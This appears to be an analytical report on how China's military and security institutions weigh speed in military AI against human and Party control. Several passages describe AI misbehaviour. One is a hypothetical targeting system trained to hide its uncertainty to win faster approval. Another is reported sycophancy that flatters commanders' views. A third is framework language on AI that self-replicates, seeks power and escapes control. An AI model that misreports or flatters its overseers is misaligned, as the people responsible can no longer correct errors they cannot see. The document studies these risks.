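# Chinese military and security views on keeping AI under human control

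## Who speaks for Chinese security on AI, and what they mean by control

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party rather than to the government. Since 2017 it has been under orders to bring artificial intelligence into its weapons, planning and command. The leaders who give those orders also want humans, and above all the Party, to keep control. In a speech on July 30, 2026, Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, called for both more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology and the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026).

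The army's official newspaper, PLA Daily, prints both demands too. An October article on the momentum behind military AI, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that once armies adopt a technical advance, it changes how they fight almost by force, and often against their commanders' wishes. The newspaper's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), published less than six weeks later, emphasizes the commanders' role. It argues that algorithms calculate quickly and sort masses of information, but people understand complex situations, judge values and carry the ultimate responsibility, so nothing can replace them in decisions about war.

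These views contradict each other less than they seem to, because the speakers have different jobs, their texts differ in authority, and they do not always mean the same thing by "control."

### The institutions

- The Central Military Commission is the Party body that commands the PLA. Xi chairs it. Purges have removed five of the six members he appointed in 2022, as Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, recounts. The one who remains is Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector, whose promotion to the Politburo Wu (2026), in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, reported in October.
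- The PLA trains, fights and develops its own doctrine, much of it at the Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University.
- The Ministry of National Defense speaks for the PLA in public and deals with foreign militaries. It does not command troops.
- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. AI concerns it mainly as a matter of spying, leaked data and domestic security.
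- The foreign ministry's arms control department presents China's position in international negotiations, including the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.
- University think tanks, such as Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, do research and take part in Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts who cannot commit their governments.

These actors are unlikely to share a single view. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) traces China's position on autonomous weapons to the practices of its economic, scientific, defense and diplomatic actors, and finds that these pull the position in different directions, so what Chinese diplomats promise in Geneva is weak evidence of what missile designers are building.

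### How much weight the texts can bear

China treats its military AI plans as state secrets, so outsiders depend heavily on texts that somebody cleared for publication.

Xi's speeches have the most authority. Wuthnow's *Can Xi Jinping Control the PLA?* describes what the Party calls the chairman responsibility system, under which the Commission's chairman decides all major issues of national defense. But Xinhua usually publishes such speeches in summary, and the summary of the July 2026 speech has one sentence on intelligent technology. Sentences like that set the direction the whole army must follow, but they don't include programs, budgets or rules for using weapons.

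Official white papers come next. They set out declared policy at greater length, but for a foreign audience. The preface to the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019) states that it aims to help the international community better understand China's defense. The *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA National Defense University, is a better guide to what officers learn. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *2020 Science of Military Strategy*, an American translation, presents it as a capstone document on current strategy.

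PLA Daily is harder to weigh. It is the Commission's own newspaper, and Lim points out that nothing appears there without institutional authorization. He reads its articles as evidence of the institution's public commitments and makes no claim about what officers privately believe. But a single article shows only that a view is permissible. In a 2021 PLA Daily column described in *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022), the censors allowed one contributor to predict that unmanned systems would take over nearly all combat and another to insist that humans must keep the "right to fire". A claim repeated year after year, as Lim found with the commander's final authority, is much better evidence of an official position.

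Military journals carry more technical detail and more doubt. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. The people who wrote these articles were addressing other Chinese specialists, so they had little reason to misdescribe the technology. But they risk their careers if they criticize the PLA openly, and even those inside it may not know about its newest programs. Bresnick therefore makes no claim about how much influence they have.

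Independent scholars and think-tank experts have the least authority, although they may speak more freely. They and the journal authors often write indirectly. Metcalf gives the example of a PLA researcher who worries about who will answer for an autonomous weapon's mistakes. Because recommending policy is the Party's role, the researcher instead summarizes Western scholars who share the worry. Metcalf found a PLA-funded paper on the ethics of such weapons, by scientists at the National University of Defense Technology, that cited only foreign sources. It is best read as an indirect statement of the scientists' own concerns, not just as a literature review.

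The public record has a large gap at the top of the military. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, reported that the Commission had published no AI strategy and warned that PLA capabilities very likely extend well beyond what open sources reveal. In 2024 Bresnick still found no official guidance on how the PLA intends to fight with AI, and thought the key terms were deliberately vague. Public texts can show what Chinese leaders want and what they are willing to be seen promising, but not what a particular drone does when it loses contact with its operator.

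### Intelligentized warfare

These texts center on intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), the PLA's name for a stage of war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. Chinese writers place it third, after mechanized and informatized warfare. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) reconstructs this sequence from 52 articles in Chinese newspapers and other media. In mechanized warfare, machines replaced human strength, and armies competed in mobility, range and firepower. Informatized warfare, from the 1990s, emphasized the networks that connect those machines, and collecting information while denying it to the enemy. People did the thinking in both stages, but in intelligentized warfare AI does some of it. One of the few articles to offer a definition said the purpose of AI is to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". The question of human control starts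 with the last of these aims, replacing human intelligence.

Chinese military views of the battlefield are fairly consistent. In the summary by NIDS (2022), the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, officers and AI make decisions jointly, unmanned systems do most of the fighting, and humans withdraw to the rear, where they set strategy and command campaigns.

The idea became policy in 2017. In July the government's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan called for AI in command decisions, military simulation and defense equipment. In October Xi told the 19th Party Congress, a meeting held every five years, to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", and Kania treats that instruction as the authoritative one for the PLA. The 2019 white paper then stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

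That white paper acknowledged that the PLA had not yet finished mechanizing, urgently needed better information systems, and lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. It set 2020 as the date for general mechanization, 2035 for basically complete modernization and the middle of the century for a world-class force. In November 2020 the defense ministry announced that the PLA had basically achieved the first of these goals. The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, then directed the PLA to speed up mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together, so the three "stages" now overlap almost entirely.

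Doctrine changed in the same period. The National Defense University revised its strategy textbook in August 2020, partly because of the shift from informatized to intelligentized war, according to the textbook's postscript as reported in the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, however, found no agreed definition of intelligentized warfare among the writers they studied. In July 2026, Xi said that the PLA should build an intelligent military system "gradually".

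Chinese military authors write of "intelligentized weapons" (智能化武器) more often than of "autonomous weapons" (自主武器). Kania calls the difference subtle but potentially significant, because the Chinese term emphasizes how intelligently a weapon selects and engages targets. The American definition of autonomy depends instead on whether a human operator has to intervene after activation. A cruise missile that uses a neural network to recognize ships is intelligentized even if an officer supervises it closely, and some Chinese researchers grade systems by "levels of intelligence" without saying much about human supervision. The PLA's official dictionary already had an entry in 2011 for an "AI weapon", which would pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

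The word may also be politically convenient, though this is an inference. Metcalf argues that the PLA is trying to reconcile two conflicting goals, gaining the benefits of autonomous machines and giving the Party absolute control over the army. Calling a weapon "intelligentized" describes the benefits without stating that it acts on its own. The term also separates most Chinese programs, in name, from the "autonomous weapons" that Chinese diplomats define very narrowly and offer to ban.

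### Three senses of control

When a Chinese officer, Party official or scientist speaks of keeping control, there are at least three things the speaker may have in mind.

One meaning of control is a commander's control over a machine. PLA Daily's contributors usually defend it as a matter of command authority, meaning the right to make the final military decision and the responsibility for it. In their view, a decision-support system may sort the data and draft the options, but only a person can bear the risk and the blame.

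Control can also mean party control of the military, summed up in the slogan "the party commands the gun". The party enforces it through commissars who serve alongside commanders, party committees that have a say in promotions, discipline inspectors and purges. Wuthnow notes a weakness in this system, since the people who check the PLA's finances, ethics and loyalty are themselves PLA officers. AI has little role in party control, except that it might help the center to command. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads the 2020 textbook as presenting AI chiefly as a way to speed up centralized decisions. If that reading is right, the same system could give Beijing more control over its officers while leaving them with less control over the weapons.

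Control can also mean human control over advanced AI itself, and the fear here is of a system that the people responsible for it can no longer direct or stop. This concern exists inside the PLA. Metcalf cites a 2019 journal article in which specialists at the Academy of Military Sciences listed, among the dangers of military AI, a superintelligence that evolves by itself and might end up "controlling society or even enslaving humanity". The same list included leaks of personnel data and gaps in military law, so the article shows that the idea could be raised in a PLA setting, but not that it was driving policy.

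Party control can hold even when control over the machine fails. Suppose the Commission orders a strike on air-defense radars along a coast, and a brigade commander launches a swarm of forty drones, which share data and divide the targets among themselves. The enemy jams the radio link, and the swarm mistakes a civilian airport's radar for a military one and destroys it. The order has come down the proper chain and a loyal officer has carried it out, but with the link jammed, the officer cannot stop the drones.

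In another version of the story, the link works perfectly and the commander can recall any drone until the last second, but he launches a day early without permission. He has disobeyed the Party even though he controlled the drones throughout.

In a further version, the drones and the commander both do as they should, but the target list came from an AI planning system. During training, that system learned to leave out its uncertainty because officers approved clean lists faster. The officers genuinely approve each list, but they cannot correct problems that the list does not show. This does not require a superintelligence, but it is a small case of the loss of control that the Academy's specialists feared on a much larger scale. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), a November article in PLA Daily on uncertainty in command, expresses a milder worry of the same kind, which is that AI has put uncertainty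 into every link of the chain of command in a less visible form, rather than eliminating it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes how much a person takes part once a system is running. With a human in the loop, each drone in the swarm that finds a radar sends back an image and waits for an officer to approve the attack. With a human on the loop, the drones attack by themselves within an area and time window the commander has set, while an officer watches and can call them off. With the human out of the loop, no one takes part after launch.

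These arrangements are less stable than they sound. If forty drones send forty requests within a minute, the officer in the loop may approve them without really checking them. The jammed swarm in the example went from on the loop to out of the loop without anyone deciding that it should.

According to Lim, PLA Daily's contributors treat the three as a progression in which commanders delegate limited autonomy and keep the authority to step in. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) notes an article in the newspaper that called "human-on-the-loop" the development trend for intelligentized command systems. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako observes that the position of China's diplomats at the United Nations talks, that weapons must stay "always under human control", also fits supervision on the loop better than human approval of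 every strike. Most of the writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan read wanted people firmly in command at the strategic level but accepted that people would have only limited control over machines at the tactical level. A minority expected machines to replace people completely in time, because war would become too fast and complex for humans.

So a Chinese promise of human control over a weapon often means only that someone can intervene, which is a much weaker commitment than requiring someone to approve each shot.

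Two positions on China's security follow from this. One is that China must field military AI at least as fast as its rivals, because the side that decides and strikes sooner will win. The other is that China must keep it under firm human control, because a force that its commanders or the Party cannot direct is itself a threat to the country.

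## The case that military competition favors speed

The argument that the PLA will put speed first goes back at least to Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writing on AI. Kania found two motives in those texts. One was fear that a "generational gap" would open between the PLA and the US military, which PLA writers call the "powerful adversary" and measure their own progress against. The other was hope that China might overtake the United States in AI, where the Americans did not yet have a decisive lead. Since the 1990s, the PLA had focused instead on weapons that hit weak points in American battle networks.

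Some of the writers also expected combat to accelerate until human thought could no longer keep pace, the "battlefield singularity" of Kania's title. She judged that the PLA valued cooperation between humans and machines and probably worried about controllability, but that it might be more willing than the US military to take people out of the loop if that brought an advantage. Her forecast was cautious because she thought the PLA's technical and command officers likely disagreed.

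The 2019 white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap, and Xi had declared that in fierce military competition "only the innovators win". In her 2020 study, Kania warned that this pressure to move quickly might lead the PLA to field weapons that were unsafe, untested or unreliable in real operations. Autonomy makes weapons more complex and therefore more prone to failures and accidents, particularly when an enemy is trying to disrupt them. The PLA had published nothing about how it tests such weapons. But Kania had no direct evidence that it had formally fielded a weapon fully matching its own definition of an "AI weapon", and she noted that at least a few Chinese experts and military scientists had begun to debate safety, law and ethics.

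A New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, published on November 23, 2026, found that Chinese military researchers still worry that AI will help US forces find, track and strike China's nuclear missiles before China can retaliate with them (summarized in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Their estimate is not evidence that the United States has done so, but military planners prepare for what they think a rival could do.

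### Why faster decisions squeeze people out

Military planners often describe combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, named it the OODA loop after those four steps. The faster side acts while its picture of the battlefield is still accurate, and its actions make the enemy's picture out of date. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the PLA, like the US military, is experimenting with AI to speed up and improve its loop.

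Suppose a headquarters needs twenty minutes to strike a mobile missile launcher. Staff spend twelve minutes gathering and sorting images and five drafting options, and the commander takes three to choose. His decision takes up only 15 percent of the time, so nobody has much reason to hurry him. Then AI cuts all the work before his decision to one minute. The process now takes four minutes, and his three are 75 percent of it. Better software can save at most one more minute, so any larger saving requires shortening his decision.

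Next, the launcher's crew learns to fire and drive away within three minutes. If the commander takes his usual time, the strike arrives too late. He can decide in thirty seconds, which in practice means trusting the system's recommendation. He can approve a whole class of targets in advance and watch, which moves him from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Or he can let the system fire by itself whenever its confidence passes a threshold. To choose any of these, he only has to believe that a late decision is worthless, even if he doesn't think machines judge better than people do.

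The enemy's commander can reason the same way. Both sides might prefer a war in which officers approve every strike, but neither can inspect the other's software, so each has to allow for the possibility that the other has already handed those decisions to AI.

A weapon's design may let commanders decide on the day of battle how closely to control it. Kania quotes a senior designer at a state-owned missile maker who expected commanders to be able to control future cruise missiles in real time, fire and forget them, or give them new tasks in flight. Such a missile allows close human control, but an officer short of time can fire and forget it instead.

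This reasoning is strongest where combat takes seconds or minutes, as in missile defense or an attack by a drone swarm. It is much weaker for decisions such as whether to blockade an island or start a campaign, because leaders have days or weeks to make them and gain little by saving three minutes. The Chinese writers whom Pollpeter and Kerrigan studied made roughly the same distinction. The reasoning also assumes that the machine's information is correct, since a headquarters that hits a decoy wastes its missile even if it takes only ninety seconds to do so.

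### Orders and proposals in 2026

Xi renewed the push for military AI in his instruction to the Politburo on July 30, 2026. He tied the "intelligent military system" to the goals the PLA must meet for its centenary in 2027, and said combat capability is the final test of modernization. According to Xinhua's summary, he also demanded "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation" and better supervision of major projects. So while Xi is pressing for speed, he has also asked for the testing that Kania feared the PLA would skip. But the summary gives no standards for that testing, and checking whether a weapon wins battles may not show whether its operators can stop it.

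Within a week of the speech, China unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" for mass air attacks, which helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources, according to Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026). The speech can hardly have prompted this, since such a system takes more than five days to build and must already have been in development.

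In August, two articles in China Military Science, the country's leading defense journal, described where such systems might lead, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian news site Internetua. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote that the PLA should gather huge amounts of combat data, display the battlefield in real time, use algorithms to produce the best plans, and use AI to automate decisions as events unfold. The aim is to stay ahead of the enemy in awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare. Zhu also expected fairly small investments in new technology to bring China relatively large strategic gains, which is close to the hope of overtaking that Kania had found nine years earlier.

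The other article, by scholars at Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology, was more restrained. It proposed strengthening joint decision-making by humans and machines, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans. It is unclear from a news summary whether Zhu wants AI to make decisions or only to prepare them faster. Still, a serving general who runs a PLA university has called in an official journal for automating decisions, so the idea is respectable in the PLA, even if it is not doctrine.

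### What the PLA has tried to buy

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looked at what the PLA has asked companies to build. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick these out of a larger set of procurement documents, and a language model to translate them. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese, and concentrated on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting.

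The requests cover every domain of war, including space and what the PLA calls the cognitive domain (people's perceptions and beliefs). Several are for ways to recognize submarines from sonar data, which would erode a major American advantage. Others are for tools that forecast unrest and political tension from news and social media, or that help operational commanders plan a response to major events. One is for a system that can control more than 80 airborne assets at once, across more than 200 miles. If 80 drones each needed a decision every ten minutes, a single operator would have to make one every 7.5 seconds.

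Most of the targeting requests, however, concern finding, locating and tracking targets, which happens before anyone decides to fire. This fits the first half of the arithmetic above, in which AI speeds up everything around the commander. It creates conditions in which the commander becomes the slowest part of the process, but it does not show that the PLA is removing the commander.

Probasco and colleagues also found small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which they read as signs of prototyping by a military that wants to learn quickly what works. Cheap, brief experiments are a good way to discover that a system is unsafe, so the deadlines do not prove Kania's warning. The danger comes if a promising prototype goes to combat units without the longer testing that should follow, and procurement requests cannot show whether that happens.

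The figure of 9,000 includes requests for anything that might support AI-enabled systems, such as data collection and suitable hardware, so it is not a count of AI weapons. The researchers found no requests for major weapons, saw nothing classified, and did not try to count requests by task. They do not know which requests produced a working product or what the PLA adopted. Since the documents have disappeared from the internet and the researchers withheld references to individual requests, outsiders cannot easily check their interpretation.

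*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul based on this research, concludes that China is pursuing military AI with striking breadth and speed. It also lists what may slow China down. The PLA has little combat experience and lacks many of the data sets that military AI needs, such as the electronic signatures of foreign radars. Building an autonomous drone is also much easier than using it well on a battlefield, where operators need training and a swarm may destroy drones from its own side.

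### The purges and the substitution thesis

The Foreign Affairs article also argues that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, and that the PLA may be tempted to use decision-support systems as alternatives to a "weak, inexperienced officer corps". This reason for automation has less to do with the enemy's speed. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, makes a similar argument about loyalty. If corruption persists in the high ranks, leaders could seek AI-enabled command to bypass officers who might disobey.

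A leader who thinks his officers are inexperienced wants software that gives them better advice, while one who thinks they are disloyal wants software that reports to him and leaves them little discretion. The second kind of software fits Mayer's reading of the PLA's 2020 textbook, in which AI mainly serves centralized command.

The evidence for either motive is indirect, because procurement requests describe products and seldom give the buyer's opinion of its own officers. *China's Military AI Wish List* states in its summary that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weak officers, but in its conclusions says only that this "may" be a particular attraction.

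The purges make the motive easier to believe. On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two members of the seven-seat Central Military Commission. Zhang was its senior vice chairman, and Liu ran the Joint Staff Department, which oversees operational planning. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. PLA Daily accused them of undermining Xi's authority as chairman. Some analysts suspect a dispute over the pace of modernization, but the reasons remain uncertain.

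The purges have been just as extensive further down the ranks. For *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) built a database of generals and lieutenant generals. They confirmed that Xi had purged 36 of them since 2022 and listed 65 more as missing or possibly purged because they missed meetings they should have attended. In February 2026, only 11 of 52 key posts had a permanent holder, and acting officers held 23. The Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, lost all four of its past commanders.

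Routine operations continued in 2025, and overall Chinese military activity in the region increased, but Lin and colleagues see signs of trouble in complex operations. In 2024 the PLA began large exercises within three or four days of what Beijing considered provocations by Taiwan. In 2025 it took 19 days on one occasion and 12 on another. Lin and colleagues think the missing commanders are the likely reason, though two exercises are weak evidence of a trend. If they are right, the purges have slowed the PLA's planning, which decision-support software is meant to speed up.

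Xi has refilled some of these posts. By August, newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior roles, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). In November, observers identified new theater commanders by their insignia and seats at a meeting in Beijing, according to The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026).

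Lim pointed out in August that Xi could restore the Commission at a single plenary session of the Party's Central Committee. The committee met from October 26 to 29, and Wu, reporting on the outcome, still describes Zhang Shengmin as the only member besides Xi. This supports Lim's view that Xi finds the vacancies tolerable, either because he values loyalty above readiness or because he now runs the military through his own staff.

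### Lim's objections

Lim takes seriously the thesis that the leadership is using AI to replace commanders, but he doubts that the strategy would work. He found almost no support in the PLA's own press for replacing commanders. If the leadership is doing so, it is acting against the army's stated position.

This objection is weaker than it looks. PLA Daily answers to Xi through the Commission, so its articles are poor evidence of a disagreement between Xi and the army. It would also be odd for a leader who distrusts his officers to announce in their newspaper that software will replace them. And software could replace officers' judgment without changing their formal authority. An officer who always signs the plan that the system recommends still makes the final decision on paper, and PLA Daily promises only that formal role.

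Lim's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that decision-support systems depend on the reports people feed them. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to report that his unit is ready, whether or not it is. His report then enters the system that is supposed to correct for unreliable officers, and the result looks like a neutral calculation. As Xi purges more officers, the data get worse and the software becomes less able to compensate for the people he has removed.

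China's leaders know about the false reports. At the end of 2025 the Commission issued disciplinary regulations that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". In PLA Daily, Lim counted some 340 articles since 2018 that connect AI with data quality or management, and the term for data fabrication appeared 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. Yet he found no article saying that fear of the purges might corrupt the data that military AI uses. The likelier explanation seems to be that nobody can print this, because it would mean blaming Xi's own campaign, but perhaps nobody in the PLA has noticed. Lim leaves the question open, but he argues that an army has difficulty fixing a problem it cannot discuss in its own press.

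False reporting would most affect systems that use readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records. These are also the systems that would help a leader plan a campaign without relying on his generals' judgment. Systems that work mainly from sensor data, such as those for target recognition, computer vision and submarine tracking, largely avoid the problem because most of their inputs don't come from officers who might exaggerate to please a superior. But people still label the training data and report the test results, and a frightened officer could falsify those too.

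The forecasting tools in the PLA's requests have a different weakness. They draw on news and social media, most of which does not come from frightened officers, but Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul warn that a foreign government could flood these sources with false signals.

False reporting does little to slow automation at the tactical level, where the pressure for speed is greatest, because sensors supply most of the data there. It does much more harm to automated planning. A swarm may correctly recognize every enemy radar on a coast, while the planning system that sends it counts ninety drones as fit to fly because a brigade reported ninety, when only sixty are.

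## The case that the military and security services want control

PLA writers defend the human commander mainly on the grounds that someone must answer for failures, and software can't. If a brigade flies sixty drones on a plan written for ninety and the attack fails, neither a court nor the Party can punish the planning software. According to a 2025 PLA Daily article cited by Lim, AI cannot settle who has authority and responsibility in command, because only a human commander can bear the risks of war and answer for them.

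The argument is roughly that, in an army, the right to give an order comes with liability for what happens next, and software that chooses the targets separates the two. Either nobody answers for a strike on the wrong ship, so nobody has a strong reason to be careful, or an officer answers for a choice he did not make, which gives officers good reason to leave the system switched off or to hide what it did.

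This argument holds even if AI becomes better at war than people, because software that outperformed every general in the PLA still couldn't be held responsible for its mistakes. Accountability can't stop a hurried officer from signing off without checking, but an officer who expects to be punished for the machine's mistakes has a personal reason to want a veto and enough time to use it.

PLA Daily's contributors argue for human control almost entirely in professional terms. In Lim's material, references to commanders, the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber references to Party control by well over 20 to one. Lim warns against concluding that the motive is purely professional, since an officer who defends the commander's prerogatives also protects the officer corps from encroachment by algorithms or politicians.

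### How often PLA Daily makes the claim

Lim collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or Party control. The number of articles that explicitly gave the commander final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, or about three a week. Over the same period, the number mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513.

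The claim therefore appeared in about 4.7 percent of the AI coverage in 2018 and 6.1 percent in 2025. Growing enthusiasm for AI has not displaced it, but its share has risen only modestly. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, while all AI coverage grew 2.6-fold. So about half of the rise in the claim's share comes from the newspaper giving more of its AI coverage to command, where writers are most likely to mention the commander's authority.

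Lim searched the full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides" or "humans bear final responsibility", and nobody sorted the articles by hand. The counts therefore measure how often the newspaper uses set phrases. They don't separate a long argument for human authority from a single sentence at the end of an article, and they may miss authors who make the same point in unusual words. The other 94 percent of AI articles in 2025 aren't evidence of opposition, since an article about drone maintenance has little reason to raise the idea. The counts do support Lim's reading of the claim as a public commitment.

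### Why an army distrusts a machine that is usually right

PLA authors also doubt that AI works well enough. In about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, they expected AI to transform battlefield awareness, decision-making, unmanned weapons and cognitive domain operations. They also feared that it would rely on biased or unreliable data, malfunction, escape human control or be manipulated by an enemy, and that it might escalate a conflict without anyone intending it. Some raised legal and ethical problems. The PLA seems to know that it may be overestimating AI, though its theorists still emphasize how much the technology could change war.

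The journal articles in Bresnick's study provide earlier and more technical evidence. Of the 59 that discuss obstacles, people at the PLA or its academies wrote 20, and engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote 16. In many of the 59, the writers feared that AI that soldiers could not trust might start or widen a war, kill civilians or fire on its own side, and they expected it to perform poorly in combat. They also worried that the PLA's standards and testing were too weak. The articles date from 2020 to 2022, before generative AI spread into military work, so they can't show what the same people think now.

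Their last worry, that untrustworthy AI will fight badly, does not depend on concern for ethics or foreign opinion. Suppose a recognition system examines 1,000 objects along a coast, 20 of which are enemy radars, and classifies 98 percent of the objects correctly. It will find nearly all the radars, but it will also flag about 20 of the other 980 objects, which may be fishing boats, weather stations or the PLA's own equipment. If the PLA fires at every flagged object, about half the missiles will go to the wrong places. An officer who checks the 40 images before launch can catch many of these errors, and the missiles saved may justify the minutes the check takes.

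Software errors also repeat. Forty drones running the same software can all make the same mistake, while forty tired officers will probably make different ones. An enemy who learns how to cause the error can cause it again the next day.

The risk of escalation gives leaders another reason to be cautious, because they want a war to start and stop on their orders. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Qi Haotian warns that a high-speed battlefield could move too fast for human commanders or "seduce" them, so that an isolated incident quickly becomes a confrontation nobody can contain. Qi thinks the risk at the strategic level goes well beyond a machine being able to launch weapons. People use AI at many points as they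 gather information and form judgments, and biased data at any of them could mislead a leader who still makes every decision personally.

This kind of caution may not last. If tests show that a recognition system makes fewer errors than the officers who check it, a commander who wanted the check for accuracy has no reason to keep it, and only the argument about responsibility would still apply.

*China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) describes a June 2026 PLA Daily article about AI systems that bend the facts to suit their users, a fault that better technology might not remove. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and because people tend to like agreement, the models learn to agree. PLA Daily called this a "severe threat" to an army that increasingly relies on automated systems. A flattering system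 can confirm a choice the commander has already made, distort the assessment behind it and leave out the alternatives. The newspaper expected more tactical and strategic miscalculation, heavier losses and more collateral damage.

This complicates the rest of the PLA's case, because the error starts with the commander. If he already believes that the enemy won't defend an island, the system will find evidence for that belief, and he will use his final authority to give orders based on it. Keeping him in charge does not help unless some person or system can contradict him. Staff officers are supposed to do that, but the purges have given them reason to keep quiet.

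### What the defense ministry said in March 2026

On March 11, 2026, defense ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin also publicly called for human primacy in military uses of AI and for human control of all relevant weapon systems, to avoid a "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

Jiang was answering a journalist's question about reports that the US Department of War was demanding unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. His objections closely followed the question. He criticized unrestricted military use of AI, its use to violate other countries' sovereignty, and the pursuit of "absolute military dominance" through a lead in technology. He also opposed giving algorithms power over life and death, which would constrain the PLA too if China applied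 the principle at home. But Xinhua's account doesn't mention any Chinese rule, test or weapon that would show how China would apply it. Jiang also objected only to AI that influences war decisions "excessively", and he didn't define how much influence would be excessive.

### What the state security minister fears

The Ministry of State Security also wants control, but mainly of other things. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published a long article on September 13, 2026, in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The first of the six risks he lists is political security. Chen wrote that hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to produce political rumors cheaply and in bulk, which threatens China's political system and ideology.

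Chen next turned to cyberattacks, naming two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI was making hacking faster and easier. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Chen then discussed espionage and data leaks, including leaks by Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products, followed by foreign technology controls and strains on social governance.

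Chen discussed war last, and argued for speed. He wrote that whoever uses algorithms to sense, judge and strike more precisely will take the initiative on the battlefield, and he cited the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as evidence that AI had become a key part of combat. So the head of China's main civilian security service treats military AI largely as something a rival may use better than China.

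AI that escapes human control is not among the six. Chen comes closest when he warns that outsiders can remotely take over the permissions of open-source AI agents, but in that case an unauthorized person is still in control. He also mentions that automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility. This is close to the PLA's argument, though he raises it as a problem of public administration.

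The political threat that worries Chen most is an enemy of the Party using AI that does exactly what they want. A perfectly obedient model would be just as dangerous in this case as a less obedient one, perhaps more. If people lose control of the AI itself, a loyal user is no protection. The two threats need different safeguards, such as filters to remove political rumors and secure test environments to stop a model from copying itself to another computer, and neither safeguard works against the other threat.

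Some measures could guard against both propaganda and dangerous malfunctions. Chen proposed a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, stronger security reviews, and faster legislation on AI research, development and use, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Officials who can inspect a model and order it offline might use that power for either purpose. But a ministry that ranks political security first will probably train its inspectors to look for political threats rather than malfunctions. Chen also wanted China to develop AI quickly. In Cowhig's 2026 translation of the article's opening, innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

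### Preparations for AI that escapes control

The Cyberspace Administration has gone further. A framework published under its guidance in September 2024 said it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might start this sequence, and it introduced a principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

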